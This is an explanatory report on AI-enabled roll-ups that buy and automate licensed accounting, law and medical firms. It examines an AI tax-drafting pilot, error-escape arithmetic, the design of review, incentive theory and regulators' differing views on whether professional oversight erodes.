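# Professional oversight in licensed firms bought and automated by AI-enabled roll-ups

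## Licensed professions and the firms buying them to run on AI

A licensed profession is an occupation, such as accountancy, law or medicine, in which the law reserves some work or signatures for licence holders. Traditionally, and often by law, licence holders also owned the firms. Outside investors have been buying into these firms for years, but since about 2022 some buyers have planned to buy many small firms in one trade, combine them, and rebuild their work around artificial intelligence, so that software does much of what professionals used to do and check. A company formed this way is called an AI-enabled roll-up. The plan matters to people outside the firms because a professional's check is often the only thing that stops a mistake from harming a client or a member of the public.

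### Why the law reserves some work

Customers have much less power over a bad accountant than over a bad restaurant, because they may never know the accountant's work was bad. A business owner whose accountant missed a deduction pays too much tax without noticing, and a client who loses a lawsuit cannot rerun it with a better lawyer. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni used the term "credence" qualities for those that are expensive for a buyer to judge even after the purchase. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, since the patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased. When buyers cannot judge quality, competition on price favours the first seller to cut work that buyers don't see, which includes most checking.

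People other than the paying client also rely on some professional work, and for that work the client's satisfaction is weak evidence of quality. A company pays its auditor, but the lenders and shareholders who read the accounts bear the loss if the audit was poor, and the company's managers may even prefer an auditor who asks few questions. Judges, similarly, rely on the cases that lawyers cite to them.

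Licensing deals with this indirectly. It requires exams and supervised experience, sets rules of conduct, and lets a board take the licence away. Economists have long doubted how well this works, since a licence also keeps competitors out. A 2015 White House report on occupational licensing reviewed twelve studies of quality and found that stricter licensing went with better quality in only two. These results are a reason not to assume that a licence guarantees careful work, but the studies compared stricter rules with looser ones across many trades, so they are weak evidence of what would happen to audits or surgery with no licensing at all.

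The reserved part of a profession can also be small. American states let only licensed accountants do audits and other attest work, in which an accountant gives a formal opinion that others rely on. But federal law lets almost anyone prepare a tax return for pay. Much of the accounting work that an acquirer (the investor or investor-backed company that buys into a professional firm) automates is therefore outside the reserved part, even where a licensed accountant has always done it.

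### The layers that catch errors

An audit of a listed American company includes the full set of checks. A junior accountant, the preparer, tests the client's records and writes up the results. A more senior accountant then reviews the file. In this report, review means examining work against its evidence before the firm issues it. A partner then gives sign-off, the formal approval that makes a professional answerable for the work, whether or not anyone reviewed it. Because the company is listed, another partner from outside the team must also approve the audit before the firm issues it.

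The remaining layers apply after the work is done. In peer review, accountants from another firm examine a sample of a firm's attest work, normally every three years. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American regulator for audits of listed companies, inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least every three years. Finally, people who lost money can sue and try to show that the professional was careless.

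An example with invented numbers shows why the early layers matter so much. A check's detection rate is the share of errors in draft work that it catches. If the reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors and the signing partner catches half of the rest, 10 percent become escaped errors, which reach the client or the public. If the reviewer has less time and catches only 60 percent, escaped errors double to 20 percent, even though the partner is as careful as before. The partner may catch less than half, because they could well look less hard at a file that someone else has already approved.

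Few kinds of work have all the layers of oversight. Peer review does not cover tax returns, and the tax authority examines well under one percent of individual returns, looking mainly for unpaid tax, so a client's overpayment can go unnoticed forever. In most of the United States, lawyers face no routine inspection, and discipline usually starts with a complaint. An opposing lawyer may find a flaw in a court filing within days, but a flaw in a will can go unnoticed until the one person who could explain it is dead. In medicine, supervising doctors, hospital committees, licensing boards and malpractice courts provide comparable oversight.

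An owner can change the early layers of oversight by choosing the software, the staffing and the hours for each job. Peer reviewers, inspectors and courts are outside the owner's control, but they see only a sample of the work or the cases that went badly enough for someone to sue.

### How a roll-up works

Roll-ups are much older than AI. Private equity (PE) funds, which buy companies and usually sell them within several years, have long used them in trades with many small owners. In *Venture Capital's Latest Strategy*, Mascarenhas describes the ordinary version as combining competitors into one company that runs more efficiently by sharing costs. In *Microsoft's Former Deals Chief to Join AI Roll-Ups Rush*, Mascarenhas and Holmes write that the AI-enabled version also buys and merges services businesses, but relies on AI to raise sales and hold costs down.

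The acquirer first buys firms, which can be very small. *Private Equity Group Raises $21.5M to Acquire Accounting Firms* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports interest in practices that bill as little as $700,000 a year. The sellers often stay on and keep a stake. The acquirer then joins the firms by moving their payroll, recruitment, technology and marketing into a shared company.

The acquirer next standardizes how its firms work, which is probably the hardest step for an AI-enabled roll-up. Fifty firms may have fifty ways of naming files and recording who checked what. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), the global body for accountants, points out in *Audit Quality* that procedures and quality controls differ between merging firms and need harmonizing. Software that drafts tax returns also needs standardization, because it works best when documents arrive in a known form. Once they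 do, the acquirer can automate the first draft, and the professional's job shifts towards checking it. The group then buys more firms and moves each one onto the existing system.

The two kinds of roll-up differ most in where the profit comes from. Suppose an acquirer buys ten firms that each earn $1 million a year and pays six times annual profit, or $60 million in all. Buyers tend to pay more per dollar of profit for a large group than for a small practice. If they will pay ten times annual profit, the group is worth $100 million, even though nobody in it works differently. An ordinary roll-up can rely on that difference and on shared overheads, but the owner has to sell the group to collect the larger part of the gain. If automation instead doubles the group's profit to $20 million a year, the owner gains each year without selling.

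The figures in that example are made up, but the doubling is a published target. In *The Future of Services* (2025), the venture capital firm General Catalyst writes that the companies it backs aim to double their profit margins, often to between 30 and 40 percent, while growing by 10 to 20 percent a year. It contrasts this with leveraged buyouts that depend on "financial engineering". The essay does not calculate the cost cuts this requires, but at unchanged prices, a firm that goes from a 15 percent margin to 30 percent must cut the cost of each dollar of revenue from 85 cents to 70, or by about 18 percent. Going from 20 percent to 40 takes a cut of 25 percent. Most of the cost of a professional firm is people's time. The savings could come entirely from typing and data entry, or partly from the hours that senior staff spend on review, and the margin alone does not show which.

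General Catalyst would answer that much of the gain is meant to come from new work, such as financial modelling for small businesses that could never afford it. That would ease the pressure on hours if clients buy the new services. When OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings, another large buyer, Thrive's founder Joshua Kushner said in the announcement (OpenAI, 2025) that the acquired businesses bring expertise and real-world data that can help improve models on specific tasks. A professional's corrections may therefore be valuable to the owner for improving models as well as for completing the client's work.

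The other claimed difference is how long owners hold the firms they buy. IFAC cites a median holding period of about five years for PE buyouts. *Blueprint for a 'Cinderella story'* (Malik, 2026) covers a current example, the accounting group Prosperity Partners' move from one PE owner, Unity Partners, to another, Lightyear Capital. By contrast, Thrive Holdings' law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, calls it a "permanent capital vehicle" in *Kirkland Advises Thrive Capital on Formation of Thrive Holdings* (2025), and Thrive Holdings' accounting group, Current, calls its own holding period "effectively forever".

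If true, this matters for oversight, because an owner who intends to keep a firm will still own it when today's errors lead to lawsuits. But Thrive Holdings dates only from 2025, so it has not yet had time to show that it will hold firms for the long term. Some AI-enabled roll-ups don't promise to do so, and General Catalyst mentions an eventual public offering for some of its companies. Some private equity deals also resemble these roll-ups. Boysen (2026), in *Ariz. Personal Injury Firm Inks $125M MSO Deal With PE Funds*, reports that Rafi Law Group, an Arizona personal injury firm, took $125 million of private equity money to invest in technology and buy other law firms.

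### Two structures that let investors in

Licensing rules often stop outsiders from owning the practice itself, so lawyers have devised ways around them. In accounting, the usual one is the alternative practice structure (APS). Licensed accountants own the audit firm, which performs and signs the attest work, while investors own a second company that holds the rest of the business. The second company supplies the audit firm with staff, technology and services under an administrative services agreement.

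Investors in medicine and law use management services organizations (MSOs), companies they own that run the business side of practices owned by licensees. Each practice keeps its patients or casework and pays fees to the MSO. According to *Private Equity Investment in Law Firms*, by the law firm Fox Rothschild, legal dealmakers adapted the model from healthcare, dentistry and accounting.

### The scale in late 2026

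Thrive Holdings is the best-documented AI-enabled roll-up in a licensed profession. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital, a large investor in OpenAI, set it up in 2025. In August 2026 Thrive Holdings raised more than $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. *Josh Kushner raised $2bn to buy the companies AI is coming for* (The Next Web) put its holdings at more than 70 businesses, mostly in accounting and IT support. *Kirkland Advises Thrive Holdings on $2 Billion Fundraise* (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026) gives the total raised since the start as more than $3 billion. OpenAI has owned part of the company since December 2025 and places its own research and engineering teams inside the acquired firms. OpenAI therefore has a stake in the business whose accountants check its software's output.

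Thrive's accounting group, Current, was called Crete Professionals Alliance until June 2026. A year earlier, Crete told Reuters that it would spend more than $500 million over two years on American accounting firms (*Thrive-backed accounting firm Crete to spend $500 million in AI roll-up*). When it changed its name, Current reported almost 30 firms, more than 2,000 employees, over $500 million in annual revenue and a pilot of AI tax preparation. Two months later, PYMNTS's *Buy the Firm, Then Rebuild It With AI* (2026) counted 48 acquired firms, and The Next Web counted more than 50, with just over 2,000 professionals. Because the headcount hardly changed, the sources probably define a firm differently, and purchases over the summer may explain only part of the gap. The Next Web notes that all the performance figures come from Thrive and are unaudited.

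Thrive is also moving into work where other licences apply. Part of the new money will pay for a platform that handles permits, inspections and certification for infrastructure. Anuj Mehndiratta, a founding member of Thrive Holdings, said that AI would not replace field work, local judgement or professional sign-off there. That commits the company to keeping the sign-off, but not to any particular amount of review before it. In October 2026 the company agreed to buy the home security firm ADT for $15.3 billion, a deal described in *ADT Acquired, Going Private Again* (Rothman, 2026). The deal had yet to close in early December. If it does, accounting will be a modest part of what Thrive owns.

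In 2024, General Catalyst set aside $1.5 billion of the roughly $8 billion it raised for its "creation" strategy, according to Fortune (2024). That is the most this fund could give to roll-ups, because the strategy also pays for starting new companies, as General Catalyst's *CAPITAL* makes clear. The firm's own essay refers to "billions of dollars" committed to the model. If that is right, some of the money must come from elsewhere. Smaller buyers have followed. Multiplier, which acquires professional-services firms and builds AI tools around them, raised $35 million in August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises AI Startup Multiplier on Growth Financing From Leading Unicorn Investors* (2026).

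General Catalyst's example from law is Eudia, which sells AI-based legal services to corporations. In July 2025 Eudia bought Johnson Hana, an Irish legal services provider with a team of more than 300 people. Johnson Hana was not a conventional law partnership. American law firms more commonly use an MSO, and most of the deals so far look like ordinary private equity. The Louisiana injury firm Dudley DeBosier moved its technology, finance and other back-office assets into an MSO named Orion Legal and sold a stake in it to Uplift Investors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2026). By June a third law firm had joined, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uplift Investors Partners with Third Firm* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight had closed more than 15 such deals in six months and was working on 100 others, according to LawFuel's *Private Equity MSO Deal Lawyers*.

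Medicine has the longest record of roll-ups, nearly all of it from before the current AI tools. US Anesthesia Partners, which the private equity firm Welsh Carson founded in 2012, bought more than a dozen anesthesiology practices in Texas, according to a 2023 Federal Trade Commission complaint about prices and market power. Cases like this can show how investor ownership affects a practice, but not what happens when the owner also automates the work.

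Accounting has the best overall count, though it too covers PE in general without separating out the AI-enabled groups. IFAC found that by 30 September 2026 PE investors held direct stakes in 46 firms that audit public interest entities, which are listed companies and others, such as banks, that matter greatly to the public. Those 46 had absorbed 56 more. IFAC describes the total as "nearly 100", although the figures add up to 102, and says it represents less than 10 percent of all PE-driven investment activity in the sector.

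Most deals involve no such audits. *The PE Takeover*, by CPA Trendlines, gives a similar figure. About 10 percent of the almost 1,000 deals it covers over ten years involved firms with assurance practices, and most of the other firms were too small to compete for audits. The usual target does tax returns, bookkeeping and advice. That lowers the stakes for financial markets, but it also means that peer reviewers and audit inspectors never checked most of the accounting work now changing hands. If review inside the firm weakens, the client may be the next person able to notice.

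## How AI changes the review of work in an acquired firm

The best-documented case of AI doing professional work inside an acquired firm is Tax AI, which drafts tax returns for the firms of Crete, now called Current. Engineers from OpenAI and Thrive Holdings spent about six months building it. In *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex*, Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues (2026) explain how it works and report results from a pilot in the 2026 tax season. They all work for one of the two companies, so they have an interest in the system's success.

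### From the client's papers to the filed return

A client who earns a salary and rents out a house might send her accountant a wage statement, a spreadsheet of repairs and an email about the weeks when the house stood empty. Without AI, someone at the firm types all this into tax software. Srinivasan and colleagues report that data entry alone can take eight hours for returns of medium or high complexity.

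With Tax AI, the accountant uploads the files and adds any notes about the client. The system sorts the documents and extracts the figures it needs, such as the rent received and the number of days on which a tenant paid a fair rent. It cites the place in the source file where each figure appears. It then maps the figures, assigning each one to a field in the tax software. The system can extract a figure correctly but still map it wrongly. For example, if the client owns two houses, it can assign a roof repair to the wrong one.

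The tax software then calculates the tax. This software is normally a program with fixed rules, which avoids the calculation errors that language models still make. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) gave current models all the facts for a set of test returns and asked them to calculate the tax. OpenAI's GPT-6, with web search, got 66 percent of the returns fully right. When the same model instead wrote a program from the tax forms and corrected it against worked examples, the program got every test return right. The errors left for an accountant to find in a Tax AI draft should therefore mostly be reading or mapping errors, plus facts that the client never supplied.

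AI agents still have trouble reading poor-quality documents. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scanned financial records, misread digits were the most common failure for seven of the ten agents. When the printed figure was itself wrong, the agents succeeded in 24 percent of attempts, compared with 41 percent on other tasks, and in most of the failures they repeated the printed figure. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) found in *Priced, not passed* that noise in scans of synthetic Brazilian tax filings broke the reading step. After they repaired that step, ordinary rule-based checks worked again. A modern wage statement is probably much easier to read than an archive scan, so these failure rates don't apply to Tax AI, though the same types of error may occur.

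The accountant then checks the draft against the sources, corrects it and approves the filing. Tax AI stores what it proposed, what the accountant changed and what went into the filed return, then compares the draft with the filed return field by field. Some differences have causes other than a mistake by Tax AI, such as the accountant's preference about presentation or a value the tax software carried forward from last year.

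The system groups similar differences between the drafts and the accountants' versions, and people review the groups. If accountants keep filling in a rental-days field that the drafts leave blank, that pattern becomes a test with a known right answer. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, looks for the cause, proposes a code change, and runs the new test along with older ones. Engineers decide whether to adopt the change, and ambiguous cases go back to the product team.

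This loop can only learn from errors that someone corrects. If nobody notices that the roof repair was recorded against the wrong house, the filed return matches the draft and the comparison shows no error. A mistake that accountants habitually miss could remain through any number of improvements, and the same software could repeat it for many clients.

### What the pilot's figures measure

Tax AI processed 7,000 returns during the pilot, enough to test it at scale but only part of the tens of thousands that Crete's firms prepare each season. The early returns were simple, based on wage statements and similar forms. More complicated returns, such as those of people with a share in a partnership, came later in the season.

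Srinivasan and colleagues report that the system saved accountants about a third of their time on tax preparation and increased the number of returns completed in a given time by about 50 percent. These may be the same result, since accountants who take two-thirds as long on each return can complete one and a half times as many in the same hours. In that case, the extra returns use up all the saved time, leaving none for closer review or longer conversations with clients. The researchers say the gain creates more room for clients, which could be true if firms used only part of it for extra returns. They don't report how long accountants spent reviewing each return before and after the system was introduced, which would be the most useful number for assessing oversight.

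One senior accountant's time on tax preparation fell from 180 hours to 15. That 92 percent cut is far above the average of a third, so she is not typical. The drop is also hard to interpret without knowing how many returns she handled in each year and whether colleagues took over any of the checking. She used part of the saved time to call every client and go through the return with them, and the rest to take on new clients and services. I think those calls can also catch omissions, because a client who hears the return explained may remember a second job that no check against the papers would reveal.

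The accuracy figure of "up to 97%" is a best result, not an average. By August the owner was reporting 98 percent, but The Next Web pointed out that the owner did not say what counts as a miss. The pilot's other measure, the share of returns with at least 75 percent of their fields correct, is clearer. It rose from a quarter at launch to 86 percent within six weeks, which is fast progress, especially as the returns were getting harder. But the threshold is low. A return that just meets it still has one field in four wrong or missing, and 14 percent of returns fell below it.

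For rental properties, the team needed about six weeks and a lot of engineering oversight to reach 90 percent precision (the share of entered values that were right) and 90 percent recall (the share of needed values that the system found). An accountant still has a lot to correct at that level.

The share of correct fields also differs from the share of error-free returns. If a return had 50 fields, each with a 97 percent chance of being right, and errors were independent, only about 22 percent of returns would be error-free. Real errors cluster, so the true share would probably be higher, but the gap can still be large. In the test by Han and colleagues, GPT-6 without web search got 83.2 percent of fields right but only 38 percent of whole returns. Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with older models in *TaxCalcBench*, where the best model got 81 percent of lines and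 32 percent of returns right. They noted that a single mistake often causes others in the lines below it. Both studies tested calculation, which Tax AI leaves to the tax software, so their results don't predict the size of the gap at Crete.

The harder problem is that the pilot measures a draft's accuracy against the return as filed, so an error that the accountant also missed counts as correct. Suppose 5 percent of the fields in a draft are wrong. If accountants catch 80 percent of those errors, 4 percent of fields differ from the filed return and the software scores 96 percent. If accountants become careless and catch only 40 percent, the score rises to 98 percent.

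The scoring can also underrate the software, because an accountant's preferences count against it unless someone filters them out. Human preparers make mistakes too, and Thrive has published no error rate for the drafts its accountants used to write, so Tax AI's drafts could already be better.

### Counting the errors that escape

What reaches the client depends on the volume of work and the quality of review as well as on the draft:

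escaped errors = returns × draft error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Here the draft error rate is the share of drafts that contain an error, counting at most one error per return to keep the arithmetic simple. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | Returns | Drafts with an error | Errors caught | Escaped errors | Escaped per 1,000 returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 10% | 80% | 20 | 20 |
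| With AI, equally good review | 1,500 | 5% | 80% | 15 | 10 |
| With AI, weaker review | 1,500 | 5% | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| With AI, total unchanged | 1,500 | 5% | about 73% | 20 | about 13 |

If reviewers catch the same share of errors as before, AI helps everyone in this example, because fewer errors escape even though the firm files 500 more returns. If they catch 60 percent, each client faces the same 2 percent risk as before, but the firm sends out 30 faulty returns instead of 20. To keep the total at 20, reviewers must catch about 73 percent. A client would reasonably care about the risk per return, while the firm's insurer would care more about the total.

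Better drafts can compensate for much weaker review. In the example, the old process let through errors in 2 percent of returns. If AI brought the draft error rate below 2 percent, each client would be less likely than before to get a return with an error, even if nobody reviewed the drafts. It is unknown whether any deployed system is that accurate on whole returns, and the pilot's figures are not enough to tell.

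The terms also affect one another. If a firm files 1,500 returns with the review hours it used to spend on 1,000, each return gets two-thirds as much review time. Drafts with fewer errors may also lower the detection rate through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its failure to flag a problem, without enough checking.

Counting errors gives a $5 mistake the same weight as a $50,000 one. Theodoro and Theodoro propose weighing errors by their cost instead. In their Brazilian setting, the cost of a missed defect is the fine multiplied by the chance of an audit, and the cost of a false alarm is the cost of the hours spent investigating it. With a hypothetical fine of $10,000 and a 2 percent chance of audit, the expected cost of a missed defect is $200, which would pay for about two hours of an accountant's time at $100 an hour. A firm that reasoned this way would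 limit its checking to about that amount. It would also put no value on finding a missed deduction, because missing one brings no fine.

### The choices that set the depth of review

Independent firms face these trade-offs too. *Transforming Busy Season* (Beastrom, 2025) describes a tool sold by Thomson Reuters that gathers client documents and prepares individual returns for review. A roll-up changes who decides how that review is done. A partner in an independent firm can set the hours for a return they will sign, whereas a central owner can set a standard for dozens of firms at once. Thrive also builds the software, so it can change the reviewer's screen as well as the schedule.

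An acquired firm that automates tax preparation has to decide how much time to allow for each review. CPA Practice Advisor's *TaxGPT Releases Autonomous Tax Workflow Agent* reports a software seller's projection that a firm with 20 people and 2,000 returns a season would save 45 minutes on each individual return and increase its review capacity fivefold. If all 2,000 were individual returns, the firm would save 1,500 hours. It could use them to review every return for 45 more minutes, or it could take on more clients. If it reviewed five times as many returns in the same total review hours, each return would get a fifth of the time. The firm could avoid that by moving its former preparers into review.

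When a person prepared the work and a senior reviewer checked it, two people could notice something odd. When software writes the draft, a firm can have the former preparer check it and keep the senior review, or save more money by making the preparer's check the only review. If each person caught 60 percent of errors, two people working independently would miss 16 percent, and one alone would miss 40 percent. Srinivasan and colleagues describe practitioners correcting values, reviewing returns and approving filings, but don't say whether different people do these jobs.

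The design of the screen affects what a reviewer can find in the time available. Tax AI cites the source of each figure. CPA Practice Advisor's *Black Ore Launches Tax Autopilot for Broad Availability* describes a competing product that also links figures to their sources and flags items that need attention. A link makes it quicker to confirm a figure that is on the return, but does little to reveal a missing one. If the client's own spreadsheet is wrong, the link leads to the same wrong number.

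Flags involve a similar trade-off. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses a simulation to explore it for food benefits in the United States. The simulation assumes that a reviewer who searches one part of a case, such as earnings, takes ten minutes and has a 50 percent chance of correcting the errors there, while checking a specific AI flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80 percent of the time. Under these assumptions, choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone costs about seven times as much as combining risk scores with flags.

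The saving is calculated from assumed numbers, not from a test of a working tool. In the combined design, reviewers check only what the AI flags in a case, and the AI can't flag income from a job that the applicant never disclosed. A tax group that built its review around flags could correct many errors cheaply while its accountants stopped looking for errors that leave no trace in the file.

Finally, an owner can decide whether anyone samples finished work. The law requires such sampling in the food benefit programme. Each month, state officials draw a random sample of households, and auditors re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and collect new information. The accuracy of the error rate therefore doesn't depend on whether the first reviewer was careful.

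An accounting group could do something similar by giving a random sample of clients' papers to accountants who had not seen the AI drafts. Tax AI already records the errors that reviewers correct. If reviewers corrected 80 errors per 1,000 returns, and the sample indicated that they had missed another 20, the firm would know that they caught about 80 percent of errors.

The sample has to be fairly large when errors are rare. If one return in 100 contains an escaped error, a sample of 100 has about a 37 percent chance of containing none, and the firm needs to sample about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a related limit for tests of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. At eight hours each, redoing the data entry for 300 complex returns would take 2,400 hours. A group that files tens of thousands of returns can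 spare those hours much more easily than a small practice can, although an owner trying to double its margin may not want to use them this way.

The instructions given to reviewers also affect how many errors they find in a sample. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited clinical notes that three commercial AI products had drafted from the same 142 consultations. They used AI models to check a list of possible errors, and changing only the review instruction moved the share of errors confirmed from 9.3 percent to 79 percent. An owner that rewrote its checklist between two samples could report that quality had improved when the returns were no better.

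## Four views of what happens to oversight

Thrive's published figures can't show whether more or fewer errors now reach clients. People who disagree about this argue mostly from incentives, the law and what investors have done elsewhere. Most of them are discussing private equity and audits, because regulators watch audits most closely. Thrive, Current and OpenAI have direct experience of a large AI-enabled roll-up, but all three gain if it succeeds.

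### Review erodes

At a Senate hearing in 1933, Senator Alben Barkley asked Colonel Arthur Carter, the head of a large accounting firm, who would audit the auditors. Carter answered, "our conscience". George Botic, a former acting chair of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, retold the exchange in his April 2026 PCAOB speech, *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*. He said that conscience has not always withstood commercial pressure. His main example was Arthur Andersen, which earned more from Enron for other services than for auditing it.

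Botic fears that investors will add to that pressure. He also suspects that investor ownership and AI together will reduce expertise at both the junior and senior levels of a firm. Junior auditors used to learn the reasons for each procedure by carrying it out under supervision. If AI takes over those procedures, people may start their careers by reviewing work they have never done. Senior partners who have sold their stakes leave soon after the deal, so fewer people remain to teach.

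In November 2025, he said in PCAOB's *The Guardians of the Truth and the Need to Define Audit Quality* that it was too early to tell whether the two changes would help or harm audits on balance. A month later he warned that profitability could come to outweigh audit quality, according to *PCAOB Officials Flag Opportunities and Risks as AI and Private Equity Expand*, an article from New York's society of licensed accountants (NYSSCPA). He is optimistic about AI itself, as long as firms choose carefully where to use it.

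Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, is concerned that outside checks are shrinking at the same time. In a May letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), she asked the PCAOB how it was dealing with private equity ownership and AI. She noted that its 2026 budget was 9.4 percent below 2025's and assumed about 120 fewer staff.

The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, went further in *Private equity in the auditing industry* (2025), concluding that the risks of private equity outweigh the opportunities. Among Dutch firms without a licence to audit public interest entities, those with private equity backing did 11 percent of statutory audits in 2023 and an estimated 30 percent in 2025. The regulator expects any damage to come through ordinary management decisions, such as giving each auditor more audits, assigning important tasks to inexperienced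 staff, and spending less on quality controls. An owner who plans to sell in five to seven years also has little reason to pay for improvements that take longer than that to show results. In the regulator's early data, though, some firms used fewer quality controls after a deal and others used more.

Britain's audit regulator has reportedly raised its rating of the risk from medium to high, and the Scottish accountants' institute wants a full review of the ownership rules. *Beyond Private Equity* (2025) describes both positions. Its publisher, Accountancy Europe, is a federation of professional bodies and takes no side.

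Liza Robbins, chief executive of the accountancy network Kreston Global, worries more about uniformity than cost-cutting. In Treasury Today's *Will auditors pay the price?* (2024), she argued that firms under one owner will end up using the same methods, so clients who think they are comparing firms are comparing one product under different brands. A flaw in the shared method then affects every firm that uses it. She was talking about audits, but her argument probably applies more strongly to a group whose firms all draft returns with the same software.

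### The measured-task argument

The economics behind these fears predates the deals. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts when some are easier to measure than others. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores neglects what the test leaves out, such as curiosity or good writing.

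Suppose a tax reviewer gets a bonus of $20 for each return. A careful review takes an hour and a quick one takes 40 minutes. In a 40-hour week, a careful reviewer finishes 40 returns and earns $800 in bonuses, while a quick reviewer finishes 60 and earns $1,200. The firm therefore pays reviewers $400 more a week to hurry, even if every manager wants careful work.

The obvious remedy is to pay for care as well, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model explains why that is expensive. In a version with two tasks, the reviewer gives an amount of attention *t₁* to throughput and *t₂* to care. The firm pays a salary *b*, plus *a₁* for each measured unit of throughput and *a₂* for each measured unit of care. Both measurements contain random error, with variances *v₁* and *v₂*. If the errors are independent, the job is worth this much to the reviewer:

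b + a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½r(a₁²v₁ + a₂²v₂)

Here *C* is the personal cost of the total effort, and *r* is how much the reviewer dislikes risk. An extra hour costs the reviewer the same on either task, so the reviewer spends every hour on the task with the higher rate. A firm that wants both tasks done must set both rates to the same level, *a*. The last term, the cost of the risk, then becomes ½ra²(v₁ + v₂).

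If care is hard to measure, *v₂* is large and the reviewer's bonus depends heavily on luck. A careful reviewer would sometimes get no bonus because an error happened to surface that month. The firm would have to pay people more to accept that risk, so it does better to keep both rates low. When nobody can measure care at all, the best contract can be a flat salary, even though throughput is easy to count. That works only if people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, as most professionals do.

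Holmstrom and Milgrom found that strong rewards for output do less harm when the worker also owns the asset that careless work would damage. A partner who owns a practice gains from every extra tax return but also loses if the firm's reputation suffers. Once the partner sells, much of that loss falls on the investor, so the investor should weaken the rewards for volume. It is dangerous to buy the firm's reputation and also set the partners steep profit targets.

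Some deals appear to do that. Joe Tarasco, who runs the consultancy Accountants Advisory Group, said in Bloomberg Government's *Private Equity Deals Leave State Accounting Boards on Sidelines* (2025) that firms backed by private equity have contracts setting out what they must achieve to earn periodic payments from their investors.

The employer in the model values care and adjusts pay to protect it, so the model alone doesn't show that investors will damage review. For that, the critics need to assume that the owner is also pursuing a measurable target. A fund that intends to sell the firm has such a target, because buyers price a firm on its profit, and skipping checks raises profit well before it leads to a lawsuit. The assumption is less convincing when the owner never sells or partners keep a large stake.

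Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should put tasks that are easy to measure in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another. A tax group could follow that advice by paying one team for throughput and giving the final review to people on fixed salaries. It could not do this if the person who handles the draft is also the only reviewer.

### Review improves

People who expect review to improve point out that it is already poor, and some of their best evidence comes from the critics. Warren's letter cites the finding that in nearly half of the audits PCAOB staff inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Small firms may do less to learn from their mistakes. According to the AFM, Dutch firms licensed to audit public interest entities carried out an average of 13 root-cause analyses (studies of why an audit went well or badly)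 in 2024, while other firms averaged 1.7. Part of that gap exists because the larger firms do more audits.

A small partnership has trouble fixing this because the partners have to pay for software and specialists out of their own income. Steve Stagner, the chief executive of Current, argues that the largest firms have had billions of dollars and whole technology departments for decades while most firms have had neither. In a statement in ITPro's *OpenAI hopes to automate IT and accounting with Thrive Holdings*, Thrive Holdings says the trades it buys into have old systems and staff stuck on repetitive work. It says it aims to improve both the employees' work and the service. OpenAI promises accuracy as well as speed. The 2026 pilot is the only published test of these stated intentions so far.

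The AFM accepts part of this case. It wrote that shared services could take pressure off auditors and leave them more time for audits. Its *Trendzicht 2026* added that mergers among the smaller firms could raise quality, but still listed private equity as a source of pressure.

Stagner defends Current but concedes to critics that roll-ups are often "cost extraction on a deadline". He says Current is different because its owner does not plan to sell and its partner firms keep equity and control of their own leadership. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, these features should help because they leave some of the cost of careless work with the people who do it. How much they help depends on the size of the partners' stakes, which Current does not give.

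Allan Koltin, a consultant who advises on these deals, defends private equity more broadly. He told Treasury Today in 2024 that audit quality had not declined and that no private equity firm had tried to cheapen the audit process. The usual explanation, which IFAC sets out, is that a firm's reputation depends on the quality of its audits, and an owner who plans to sell must consider what the next buyer will want. When Source Global Research (2025) asked audit clients why more private equity ownership would be good for the profession, the second most important reason, after money for technology, was that the new owners would have more incentive to deliver high-quality audits.

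But Koltin's own description of clients weakens the brand argument. In *What Grant Thornton's acquisition of CBIZ actually signals* (Britton, 2026), he says they care whether the firm can meet their needs, charge a fair price and respond quickly. A firm can do all three while checking its work less, because clients can't see the checking. The brand argument is strongest for failures large enough to make the news, which can destroy an audit firm. It is much weaker for small errors, such as a roof repair entered in the wrong column of a small landlord's tax return.

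### The safeguards hold

The alternative practice structure exists because state rules require licensed accountants to hold at least 51 percent of a registered firm. European Union law requires auditors to hold most of the votes in an audit firm. People who trust these rules think an investor can do little damage, because an owner who wanted a careless audit would have to find a partner willing to sign it and risk a licence and career for someone else's profit.

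They can also point out that commercial pressure is much older than private equity. Arthur Andersen's partners owned the firm, and its audits of Enron still failed. If professional ownership did not prevent that, inspection and the threat of losing a licence may matter more than who receives the profits.

Grant Thornton, one of the largest American firms with a private equity owner, has said it put safeguards in place so that its auditors decide on promotions, staffing and which clients to accept. Dale Mullen, the vice chair of Virginia's accountancy board, told Bloomberg Government in September 2025 that he had not seen a case in which private equity on the audit side of a practice had a negative effect. Koltin says he knows of no owner who has caused a breach of auditor independence since outside ownership began in the mid-1990s.

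Mullen and Grant Thornton both think the rules still need work. Mullen said his board would not wait for a problem before acting, and Grant Thornton wants updated rules on conflicts of interest. Other regulators doubt that updating the rules is enough. Washington State's board wrote that guidance cannot resolve the conflict between what private equity investors want and what independence requires. Haley Lyons, who chairs Oregon's board, asked how anyone would uphold quality over time under short-term owners.

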